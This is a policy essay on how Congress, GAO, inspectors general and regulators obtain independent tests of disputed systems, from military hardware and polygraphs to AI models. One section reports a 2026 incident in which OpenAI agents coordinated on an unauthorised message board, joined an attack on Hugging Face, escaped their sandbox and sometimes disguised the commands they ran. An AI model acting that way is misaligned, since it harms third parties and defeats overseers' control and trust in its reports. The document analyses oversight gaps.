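Trophy, a vehicle defense system from the Israeli company Rafael, detects rocket-propelled grenades and missiles in flight and destroys them before they hit. The US command running the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had urgently requested this kind of protection. For two weeks in early 2006, testers at a naval range in Virginia fired at a Trophy system on a Stryker, a wheeled troop carrier, according to Roosevelt of the trade newsletter Defense Daily. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation then estimated that it could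 have Trophy on a demonstration vehicle in the first half of 2007. Crane's *Trophy vs. Quick Kill* quotes an NBC report that the office planned to try it on three Strykers in Iraq.

The Army preferred Quick Kill, which Raytheon was developing for the Army's next generation of vehicles under a $70 million contract. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), prototypes were planned for fiscal 2009. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives heard at a 2006 hearing that the Army and a Pentagon office for urgent purchases had advised against further testing of Trophy because of technical problems and possible collateral damage. They also heard that soldiers would not get the Army's own system until at least 2011.

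Collateral damage was a serious worry because soldiers often walk beside a troop carrier and an interception could injure them. Tests can measure that danger, so the worry was a better reason to continue testing than to stop.

In September 2006 NBC accused the Army of manipulating information to favour Quick Kill. Major General Jeffrey Sorenson, who helped run Army procurement, disputed the report. According to the Army News Service (2006), officials said they did not want to give soldiers a false sense of security. After two House hearings, Senator John Warner asked for an independent study, which the Institute for Defense Analyses finished in spring 2007. Coyle testified that the study found Trophy the furthest along of the systems and ranked Quick Kill ninth for technical readiness.

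The institute recommended that American evaluations of Trophy continue, including work to fit it to a Stryker. The Army replied that it still believed Quick Kill would protect soldiers best, according to Globes' *Congressional c'tee revives Rafael's "Trophy"*. The study compared how ready the systems were but did not fire the same rockets at both, so nobody could say whether Quick Kill would be worth the wait.

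Raytheon was still preparing Quick Kill for formal government tests in January 2013, although it said the system had just destroyed several kinds of threat in a company trial (Al Defaiya's *Raytheon's Quick Kill™ Defeats a Set of Threats*, 2013). The Army eventually became willing to accept a system "not invented here" as a stopgap, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense For Tanks*. In February 2017, the Army approved the rapid installation and testing of Trophy on its Abrams tanks, DOT&E reported.

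The later tests were much more demanding than a two-week demonstration. By September 2019 the Army and Marine Corps had completed 62 live-fire tests, some of them in rain, near concrete walls or against a cluttered background. A platoon also took its Trophy-equipped tanks through a mock battle and gunnery exercises at Fort Bliss, Texas. According to DOT&E, testers then fired four inert grenades at a system to check whether the driving and shooting had upset its calibration. DOT&E later reported that Trophy had intercepted most of the incoming threats and that the tank's own armour gave adequate protection. By then the Army had stored Trophy kits where it could quickly fit them to its tanks.

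NBC and its allies were right that Trophy was the more advanced system, and the Army's preference for Quick Kill probably left some crews without protection they could have had years earlier. But the later tests do not prove that Trophy was ready for Iraq in 2007, because Rafael had changed the system since the Virginia trial. The Army also put Trophy on tanks and chose a different system to try on the Stryker, so the doubts about using Trophy on a lighter vehicle may have had some basis.

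### The A-10 and the F-35

The Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 and give much of its work to the F-35, a stealth fighter. The A-10 is a slow, heavily armed aircraft from the 1970s, designed to attack enemies close to friendly troops. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017, Congress barred the Air Force from retiring the A-10 until DOT&E had compared the two aircraft. Ritchie had needed Astin's consent for his test, but Congress chose the tester and gave the Air Force a strong reason to cooperate.

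According to The War Zone, the comparison covered three missions: close air support (attacking enemies near friendly troops), directing other aircraft's attacks from the air, and protecting the rescue of people behind enemy lines. The aircraft flew from Edwards Air Force Base over ranges in California and Arizona. Defense Daily reported that the flights began in April 2018, paused while A-10s supported combat operations, and ended in March 2019.

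DOT&E found that the A-10's usual load of weapons let it make more attacks than the F-35, "particularly in the test environment". But much of the report is redacted, and the published passages don't establish which aircraft did better overall. Defense One's *The A-10 and F-35 competed in close air support tests years ago* (2023) concluded that the report raised more questions about whether the F-35 could fill the A-10's role.

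While the tests were still under way, POGO argued in *Close Air Support Fly-Off Farce* that they were unlikely to reveal anything of real value about how the F-35 would support troops in realistic combat. DOT&E later confirmed some of the problems with the test design. According to Sandboxx's *F-35 versus A-10 showdown revived as new documents come to light*, the aircraft carried only inert weapons, and neither the helicopters in the test plan nor any ground troops were available. DOT&E did not think these problems invalidated the results, but wrote that future tests might need a more dynamic and representative setting.

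The missing ground troops matter most. A pilot giving close support has to work out where the friendly soldiers are while they are moving, under fire and perhaps giving confused directions by radio. Without those soldiers in the test, evaluators can count attacks but learn much less about whether the pilot would attack the right people.

The choice of enemy also affects the result. Over a range with few air defences, an aircraft that carries plenty of weapons and can stay near the troops has an advantage. If the testers add modern anti-aircraft missiles, stealth becomes more valuable. Fino (2017), in *The Coming Close Air Support Fly-Off*, warned that data from such a contest would reflect human choices even if the data looked impartial. This is a good reason to report each setting separately, since a single overall score would depend largely on how many easy and dangerous missions the testers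 had included.

Publishing the results took longer than running the tests. In May 2019 the Director of DOT&E told a House panel that he hoped to deliver the report by the end of the year, but his office did not complete it until February 2022. POGO requested a copy that April, got no answer and sued. A redacted version became public in 2023, more than four years after the last flight. In principle the delay also prolonged the ban on retirement, which depended on the report. Congress could have avoided these delays by setting a deadline for DOT&E and requiring an unclassified summary.

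### What a rejected AI system would need

Neither political pressure nor the officials' reputation reliably indicated which products deserved a new trial. Members of Congress wanted tests of a powder that did nothing, a vest called Dragon Skin that came apart in the heat, and a rocket defence that the Army later put on its tanks. Ritchie was wrong about the powder even though satisfied customers, a well-known chemist and 28 senators supported him. The Army was probably right about Dragon Skin, but it then spent years waiting for Quick Kill.

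None of these four disputes involved AI, so applying their lessons to AI is an inference. Suppose a coast guard uses a model that searches drone video for people in the water. It rejects a small company's rival model after a brief demonstration, and a senator demands a fair trial. An independent evaluator should have three groups of crews search the same video: one with the current model, one with the rival, and one with no model. The third group corresponds to Astin's untreated batteries. Without it, the coast guard might choose the better of the two models when neither helps.

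Both companies should submit a final version before the trial, and neither should have seen the video. They and the coast guard should sign a document that defines a detection and a false alarm and limits computing power and response time. The people scoring the results should not know which model produced them. Each company could have one chance to correct its installation before scoring begins. After that, a company that blamed its failure on a wrong setting would have to show that the tester had broken the signed procedure.

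The video should include calm water in daylight, fog, darkness and rough seas, and testers should report results separately for each. It should also include enough clips to reveal a real difference between the models. If one model misses 10 percent of people and the other 15 percent, 20 clips containing a person would produce about two misses against three, which could easily be chance. Roughly 700 such clips would usually be enough to show the difference.

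The losing company will soon say that it has a better version. It may be right, as Pinnacle may have been about its corrected adhesive, but the coast guard cannot run a full trial for every update. A reasonable rule would let the company back in if it paid for a test on a small set of fresh, hidden clips and its new version beat the old one.

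## Formal studies, subpoenas and the auditors' right of access

Congress can also order a study. A study is easier to get than a test gate or a funding freeze, because nobody has to stop buying or selling the system in the meantime. The request usually goes to GAO, the National Academies (a private non-profit body of scientists, engineers and doctors that advises the government), or an inspector general (an auditor inside an agency who reports to both its head and Congress).

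### Who conducts the study

| | GAO | National Academies | Inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | A law, a committee or a member of Congress; GAO chooses the method | Usually a law that tells an agency to commission the study; the agency and the Academies agree on the wording | The inspector general, unless Congress orders a particular review |
| Who pays | GAO, from its own budget | Usually the agency that commissions the study | The inspector general, from a separate line in the agency's budget |
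| Usual time | Several months to a year and a half | A year and a half to two years | Several months to more than a year |
| Access to records | Legal right to agency records | Whatever the agency and others agree to provide | Legal right to the agency's records, and subpoenas for outsiders' documents |
| Own tests | Occasionally | Very rarely | Occasionally |

GAO gives priority to studies required by law, then to requests from committee leaders, and then to requests from individual members if it has staff to spare. An agency that dislikes a National Academies study can try to narrow the question when it negotiates the contract, so it is better for Congress to write the question into the law. Inspectors general know their agencies well, but the president can remove them, as President Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

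The auditors' own tests are mostly undercover. In 2015 ABC News reported that the Homeland Security inspector general's staff had carried fake bombs and weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. GAO's auditors recently posed as members of the public and reported faults that made government websites hard for disabled people to use. By May 2026, nine of 23 agencies had not fixed the fault reported to them, according to FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them*. GAO could test an agency's public chatbot in much the same way without asking permission, but it could not test a model that picks targets on a classified network. For such systems it normally has to rely on tests run by others.

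### The Patriot missile in the Gulf War

In January and February 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot missiles tried to shoot them down. President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Raytheon plant that made Patriots that the missiles had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The Army later lowered its estimate of the success rate to 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel. In April 1992, while a House subcommittee was asking questions, the Army lowered the estimates again, to just over 70 and 40 percent.

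The subcommittee's chairman asked GAO to check the claim. GAO could not recreate the engagements, so it reviewed the Army's evidence for each one and interviewed the people who had assembled it. It published its findings in September 1992 as *Operation Desert Storm*. The Army said it had high confidence that the Patriot had destroyed or disabled the Scud's warhead in about 25 percent of engagements. GAO found the strongest kind of evidence for only about 9 percent, or roughly four Scuds. This evidence included Scuds found with holes from Patriot fragments and radar tracks of debris after the explosion.

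For the other 16 percent, the radar data proved that a Patriot had come close to a Scud but not that it had come close enough to destroy it. The Patriot's fuze could set off the warhead at several times the distance at which it was likely to destroy a Scud, and the system would still record a probable kill.

GAO concluded that nobody could know how often the Patriot had failed, though people sometimes cite its report as finding a 91 percent failure rate. American commanders had left their portable data recorders off because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down in battle. Even with unlimited access, auditors could not recover data that had never been recorded. The same would be true of an AI system whose owner does not log what it was shown and what it did.

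GAO had more success with a narrower question. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have protected them did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the software. The system counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer could store one tenth only approximately, and the error grew while the battery stayed on. After 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. Records and arithmetic were enough because the fault occurred the same way every time, and engineers could check the explanation on another Patriot.

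The Army stood by its lower estimate of the Patriot's success. It kept improving the missile, and in 1994 it chose a new interceptor that hits its target directly instead of exploding nearby. GAO's report made the original claim hard to repeat, but nobody was required to run a realistic trial to replace it.

### Polygraph screening

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. After a spy scare at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory in 1999, Congress told the Department of Energy to screen thousands of employees with polygraphs. Scientists at the laboratories objected that the tests were unreliable. The department then commissioned a review from the National Academies. A committee led by the statistician Stephen Fienberg worked on it for about 20 months and published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* in 2003.

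The committee analysed the 57 existing polygraph studies it found good enough, and ran no tests of its own. For each study it calculated an accuracy index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory experiments and 0.89 in the few studies of real cases.

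These scores sound good, but most of the studies concerned a specific event, such as a theft. An examiner who screens employees has no known event to ask about, and very few of the people are spies. The committee worked out what would happen to 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, if the index were 0.90:

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
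| Strict enough to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient enough to spare most innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the strict setting, about one in 200 people who failed would be a spy. The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees.

This calculation is the most useful part of the study for anyone judging a screening system, including the model that flags benefit claims for fraud in the earlier example. An outsider who knows the system's error rates and roughly how many people are guilty can do it without access to the system. But somebody must have measured the error rates properly, and most vendors of a new AI system will not have 57 usable studies of it.

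Congress had required the department to write new polygraph rules that took the review into account. In April 2003 the department proposed to keep its programme unchanged. At a Senate hearing that September, it said it would instead cut the number of people subject to mandatory screening from a possible 20,000 or more to about 4,500. In 2006 it stopped routinely screening applicants and employees without specific cause. The CIA and the NSA, which had not commissioned the study and did not have to respond to it, continued to use the polygraph for screening.

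### GAO's right to records

By law, agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their duties, activities and finances. If an agency refuses, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send a formal demand, and the agency has 20 days to answer. He can then report the refusal to Congress and the president and, after another 20 days, sue. Some intelligence work is exempt. The president or his budget director can also block a lawsuit over certain records, such as internal deliberations, by certifying that their release would substantially impair the government's operations.

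GAO's rights over private companies are much narrower. It can examine and subpoena a federal contractor's records if they are directly pertinent to the contract. The standard clause for commercial purchases does not require the contractor to create records it does not already keep. The Pentagon's flexible agreements for prototypes include a similar clause when they exceed $5 million, though officials can waive it in exceptional cases. OpenAI signed one of these agreements, worth up to $200 million, in June 2025. GAO could presumably ask for safety tests that the company ran under that agreement, but not for tests of a model it sells only to the public. A developer that receives no federal money can refuse GAO's requests altogether.

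#### Walker v. Cheney

GAO has gone to court over records only once. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a group that wrote the Bush administration's energy policy. Two senior House Democrats, then in the minority, asked GAO to find out whom the group had met and what it had spent. Cheney refused to give GAO most of the records, and Comptroller General David Walker sued him in February 2002.

Judge John Bates dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. A federal court can hear a case only if the person suing has suffered a definite injury. Bates held that Walker had suffered no such injury himself and that the injury to Congress was too vague, particularly since neither chamber nor any committee had issued a subpoena or authorised the lawsuit. GAO did not appeal.

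In 2017 Congress passed a law that expressly authorises the Comptroller General to sue for agency records and requires courts to recognise this authority. The law addresses part of Bates's reasoning, but the injury requirement comes from the Constitution, which Congress cannot amend by statute, so a suit by GAO would still be risky.

#### The DOGE audits

Agencies have recently exploited this weakness. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined what access the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting operation, had to computer systems at six agencies. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer its requests about access. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices*, the general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration told GAO that it lacked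 the authority to audit for a ranking member (the senior minority-party member of a committee). GAO replied that the law gave it ample authority, but it published its report without the records.

Two of the agencies told GAO that their DOGE teams had caused no security or privacy incidents. GAO could not verify this because the two agencies denied it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity (MeriTalk's *GAO: Agencies Failed to Provide Full Records on DOGE System Access*). One of the two, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, called the review a "fishing expedition". In a separate review, GAO did not get all the ethics and training records it wanted from the president's office and 10 agencies (MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance*).

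An agency that refuses to show GAO its access logs could just as easily refuse to show it an AI model's error logs. For now, GAO can do little more than publicise the refusal. A committee can help by issuing its own subpoena for the same records, which would also fix one of the defects Bates found in Walker's case.

### GAO's review of military AI

GAO got more cooperation from the Pentagon for a review of military AI that it published on 14 October 2026. From more than 300 AI projects, it picked 10, including systems that identify targets and process surveillance, and surveyed an official involved in each. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their projects' requirements did not follow the Pentagon's 2021 "responsible AI" tenets, which cover testing and monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment,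 according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Ten officials cannot represent 300 projects, and some of the ten were working on early-stage projects. The officials were also judging their own work, which would normally make a project look better than it is, so their admissions are fairly credible. But the survey did not measure how often a target-recognition system mistakes a tractor for a tank.

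GAO also checked the Pentagon's progress against its own plan. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished. The division in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). GAO recommended a charter for the council and enough staff for the division. The Pentagon agreed, although its officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Neither recommendation would require anyone outside a project to test its system.

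### What a subpoena can obtain

A congressional subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify. Committees can issue one to private companies as well as officials, often on the chairman's signature alone. The information has to serve a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to pass a law, but the committee doesn't need to suspect a crime. A company cannot refuse merely because the documents contain trade secrets.

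If the recipient refuses, the chamber can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. A conviction carries up to a year in prison. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, served four months in 2024 for defying a House subpoena. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to do so when an official withholds information on the president's instructions.

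A chamber of Congress can sue to enforce a subpoena. In 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website that many people suspected of helping sex traffickers. Its chief executive refused to comply, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court. That August, a judge ordered him to produce the documents. They showed that Backpage had used an automatic filter to delete words suggesting that a girl was under age, and had then published the advertisements. The senators learned how the filter worked from employees' emails, without running the software.

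Lawsuits are slower when the president is involved. The House sued Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in August 2019 after Trump directed him not to testify. The case produced seven judicial opinions before the two sides settled in May 2021, when Trump was out of office. Lawfare's *Why the McGahn Agreement Is a Devastating Loss for Congress* explains that the courts never decided whether a president's advisers are immune from congressional subpoenas to testify. The House must reissue its subpoenas after each election, so a recipient who can delay for two years may avoid complying.

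#### Documents and the model itself

A subpoena can get a developer's past test results, incident logs, internal warnings and messages about whether to delay a release. These records may reveal a failure that the company did not publish. GAO found omissions in the Army's report on the Bradley by comparing it with the notes of the official who had watched the tests.

But a subpoena can obtain only information that already exists. If nobody has measured how well a model can help a novice make a nerve agent, no document contains the answer. The committee cannot use a subpoena to order the company to run the experiment. It can ask the chief executive under oath what the model would do, but he may not know.

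A committee might try to subpoena a model's weights, since they are files. The company would almost certainly fight this in court, and it would have a good argument that a congressional office is the wrong place to keep something foreign spies want to steal. Testers would also need many specialised chips, the software that runs the model, and the safety filters and tools that customers use with it. They would need the developer's help with much of this, and a subpoena for files does not oblige the developer's engineers to give it.

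To get a real test, Congress would have to pass a law that names a tester, pays for the test and requires the developer to provide access to the version in use. It could include these terms in the mandate for a GAO or National Academies study. A committee that has subpoenaed embarrassing documents may also persuade the company to accept a test voluntarily.

### What Congress got from AI companies in 2026

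Members of Congress started with letters about the break-ins by AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July 2026. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui wrote to OpenAI, and 22 wrote to Anthropic. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that they asked how OpenAI monitored its agents and whether the models had evaded its controls. The two letters contained 23 questions in all and set a deadline of 24 August. In a third letter, Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings with the chief executives under oath. Members of the minority cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

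Both companies replied, but neither supplied the logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic did not say how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that OpenAI had handed over some logs on 31 August, a week late. Mother Jones is probably mistaken about the logs, since Reuters reviewed OpenAI's reply and found no log of the hack, according to *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* (The Indian Express).

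In reply to the letters, OpenAI told the members that it was developing ways to shut AI systems down automatically, would monitor their actions more closely, and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. Casar said the reply also revealed serious security errors, including a badly built sandbox. But outsiders had no way to check whether the new precautions worked.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley had a stronger position because he chaired a subcommittee, but he too began with a letter. On 9 September he opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers and documents due by 1 October. The next day Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen came closer to requesting a test by asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesman answered both senators by pointing to the company's own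 investigation and published report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

The most detailed outside account came from people OpenAI had invited. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at the company reviewing records of what its agents had done. METR took no payment for the work. The researchers found that more than 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent at some point made it appear that it had run a different command.

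No congressional letter had produced anything like this review, but it had gaps that perhaps only compulsion could have closed. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and it did not establish when OpenAI had found out. Hawley also complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. They could read what the model had done in July but could not test whether it would do the same again in a similar situation.

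Officials also give letters very little weight when a subpoena is unlikely to follow. On 5 August 2025 the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that DOT&E had 251 programmes on its oversight list. Two days later DOT&E removed 94 of them. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) wrote that the Pentagon had also refused to show her any analysis behind its cuts to DOT&E. In August 2026 she and Representative Donald Norcross were still asking for that analysis.

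### The contractor order of 20 November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 and will gain control, and with it the power to subpoena, on 3 January 2027. On 20 November President Trump issued Executive Order 14438, *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting*.

The order requires every federal contractor and subcontractor to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of any congressional request, including those already pending, about its work or communications with the executive branch. If the White House or the agency decides that executive privilege, the president's right to keep certain deliberations confidential, covers some of the communications, the company must follow instructions to withhold them. Agencies must consider penalties for companies that disobey, including cancelling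 their contracts and barring them from new ones, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

#### Reasons and objections

The White House accused some congressional leaders of "harassing private companies that contract with the federal government", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*. Trump's order also gives practical reasons. Agencies might stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if it could end up in Congress, and would then have to do more of the work themselves. Contractors may also not know which documents the government considers privileged, and the government might have to go to court separately to protect them (FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*).

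This concern has some merit. If the NSA emails an AI company about the flaws in American networks that worry it most, the company should warn the NSA before sending that email to a committee. A duty to notify the agency would solve most of this problem, and committees can receive secret information in closed session. The duty to withhold goes much further, because it could let the officials under investigation decide what the investigators see.

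Jamie Raskin, who is expected to chair the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", and Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop it was clearly unconstitutional. Courts recognise executive privilege but do not treat it as absolute, and how far it covers private companies is also in doubt. In August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it can extend to some communications with "private advisers". The order covers all contractors, whether or not they act as advisers.

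The order's wording is vague on points that matter to auditors. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) notes that the order does not define a "congressional request", so it might include an informal letter from a single member. The firm's lawyers also asked whether it covers requests from GAO and discussions of export licences, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. The White House has no deadline for its review, so it could delay an investigation by taking its time.

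#### What it means for AI companies

The order will matter to AI developers because many sell to the government, directly or through other contractors. Suppose a committee wants to know what CAISI found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and why officials then allowed the release. OpenAI's emails with the Commerce Department would be obvious candidates for a claim of privilege. If the claim succeeded, Congress might be unable to learn from OpenAI what the government's testers had told the company.

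A request for the Hugging Face logs should be different, because they record what OpenAI's agents did during the company's own test and are not communications with the executive branch. On a fair reading, the White House could not require OpenAI to withhold them. But Mayer Brown advises large companies not to assume that the order does not apply to them just because an inquiry is unrelated to their federal work. A developer reluctant to hand over its logs could also use the uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

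Congress can still subpoena a company or hold it in contempt despite the order. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) warns that contractors may have to choose between being held in contempt of Congress and losing their contracts. For a company with large federal contracts, losing them is probably the more frightening threat in the short run. The Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute a company for obeying the president, so a committee would have to sue and might wait a year or more for the documents.

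Committees can reduce the delay by asking for the developer's own test results and incident logs, which are harder to call privileged, before its correspondence with officials. They could also start with companies that have little federal business to lose. Senator Richard Blumenthal, co-sponsor of the bill to make developers take part in federal testing, is expected to chair a major Senate investigative panel, where he could seek the evidence that his bill was meant to collect.

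AI testing will have to compete for the new committees' attention. The statements that Hendrix and Jackson (2026) collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* were, in late November, mostly about Nvidia, its export-control compliance and the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Several Democrats also want to investigate Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Nvidia. His department includes CAISI, so in the same investigation the committees could ask for the centre's test reports and ask what Lutnick meant when he wrote that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

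## Regulators with a right to inspect the system themselves

A congressional committee can demand a company's documents, but a regulator that approves products can demand the product itself. If the company refuses, the regulator can withdraw its approval, and customers must then stop using the product. California used this power on voting machines in 2007. The European Commission gained a similar power over AI models in August 2026, but it does not approve models before their release, so it must rely on other penalties.

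### California's review of voting machines

California's counties may use only voting systems approved by the Secretary of State, the state's chief elections officer. The Secretary must review those systems periodically and can withdraw approval from any that prove defective, obsolete or otherwise unacceptable. Debra Bowen announced a "top-to-bottom" review when she became Secretary of State in January 2007, although the machines had already passed federal testing. When anyone asked for an independent review, the makers often replied that their source code (the program as its engineers wrote it) was confidential, according to *Risks of e-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007).

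In March Bowen gave one maker, Election Systems and Software (ES&S), 30 days to deliver a working copy of its InkaVote Plus system with the source code, and to pay the reasonable costs of reviewing that code. The California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software Inka Vote Plus* describes what followed. Although ES&S would pay, Bowen would choose the reviewers, so the company could not reward a lenient one with more work.

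Bowen, the California Secretary of State, hired the University of California. Matt Bishop of its Davis campus and David Wagner of Berkeley led the work and recruited researchers from around the country. There were 42 in all, according to *California voting systems code review now released* by Blaze, who led one of the teams. They examined systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to UCSB, the university's Santa Barbara campus, 43 of the state's 58 counties used these systems. For each system, a red team tried to break in, six or seven people read the source code, and two or three read the manuals and earlier test reports. Bowen also had a separate team check whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

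All three red teams succeeded. In the most worrying attack, a virus on one voting machine could infect the county's central computer when the machine returned its results, and that computer could then infect every machine in the county at the next election. On some systems a voter could plant the virus in under a minute while voting. Bishop and Wagner also described elementary mistakes. One maker had built its own name into the software as a password, and another program encrypted a password only by adding three letters to the end. Federal testing had repeatedly missed flaws like these, so the state had good reason to run its own test.

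#### The makers' objections

Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) called the review an unrealistic worst case because the red team had spent weeks alone with the machines in a laboratory, without the seals, cameras and poll workers that protect a real election. Sequoia compared this to testing a bank vault after sending home the guard and the tellers and removing the alarm. It wanted the testers to attack a mock county that followed the normal precautions. Hart InterCivic (2007) complained that the report on its system ignored defences such as storing each vote in three places. Diebold objected that the state had not tested its newest software, according to Engadget's *Voting machine producers criticize critiques* (2007).

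Diebold's objection was weak, because the review covered the versions that California had certified. Sequoia had a better point. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the red teams deliberately assumed nothing about the precautions counties might take. Their tests could therefore show that an attack was possible, but not how likely anyone was to succeed in a busy polling place. A mock county would have measured that likelihood better, but precautions vary between counties and between poll workers, and Bowen needed to know how much the machines' security depended on them.

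Some of the precautions were also weaker than Sequoia believed. Sequoia said nobody could remove a tamper-evident seal without leaving a trace. Later that year, testers removed the seals from a machine made by another company, ES&S, with household chemicals and simple tools, and could replace them without detection. This result casts doubt on seals in general.

The reviewers also complained that they had too little time and access. In *More on the California Voting Machine Review*, security expert Bruce Schneier quotes Bishop as saying that the study started only in mid-June and had to end on 20 July. Some documents arrived a week before the end, and some useful software never came. Blaze's team spent its first week waiting for Sequoia's code. Schneier warned that a maker could escape embarrassment next time by delivering its worst code late. The reviewers still found serious flaws, but finding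 none in so little time would have been weak evidence that the machines were secure.

The law set the deadline, because a withdrawal of approval could affect only elections at least six months away and California's presidential primary was on 5 February 2008.

#### What Bowen decided

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval from all the tested systems and immediately restored it with conditions. Counties could use Diebold's and Sequoia's electronic voting machines only for early voting, plus one machine in each polling place on election day for voters with disabilities. They also had to hand-count every ballot cast on those machines. Hart's machines and all three companies' paper-ballot scanners stayed in wider use, with stricter security and audits. No system could use a modem or a wireless connection, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions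 Applied for Use*.

These decisions suited the evidence, because the reviewers had shown that software could corrupt an electronic count, and a hand count of paper records can expose the corruption. Bowen also avoided leaving counties without equipment six months before a primary.

ES&S did not agree to take part until 25 June and delivered the last items the next day, too late for the university to test InkaVote Plus. Bowen withdrew the system's approval because the company had prevented the review. Private firms working for the state then tested the system and found serious design flaws, including a way to switch off the warning that a voter has marked too many candidates. In January 2008 Bowen approved InkaVote again, but only as Los Angeles used it, to alert voters to mistakes and help those with disabilities mark a ballot. The approval did not allow it to record or count official votes.

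The threat worked, since ES&S got no further approval until it had gone through a test. But the company lost little by stalling, because Bowen restored approval before the February primary, the first election the withdrawal would have affected. A larger penalty for each week of delay might have led ES&S to submit the machine on time.

### From a question to a test under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and lets the Commission, acting mainly through the AI Office, check whether they comply. A company can release such a model in the European Union without asking permission, so the AI Office has no approval to withdraw. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act as adopted in 2024 presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, attack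 them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. An open licence does not exempt such a model, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

A provider might declare that its new model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus, while the AI Office suspects that the provider tested only last year's model. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. Before making the request, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, a more formal version of the talks any regulator has with a company.

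If the provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, regardless of the provider's answers, but only if the model is one with systemic risk. In both cases, the Office must consult a board of member state representatives but does not need its consent.

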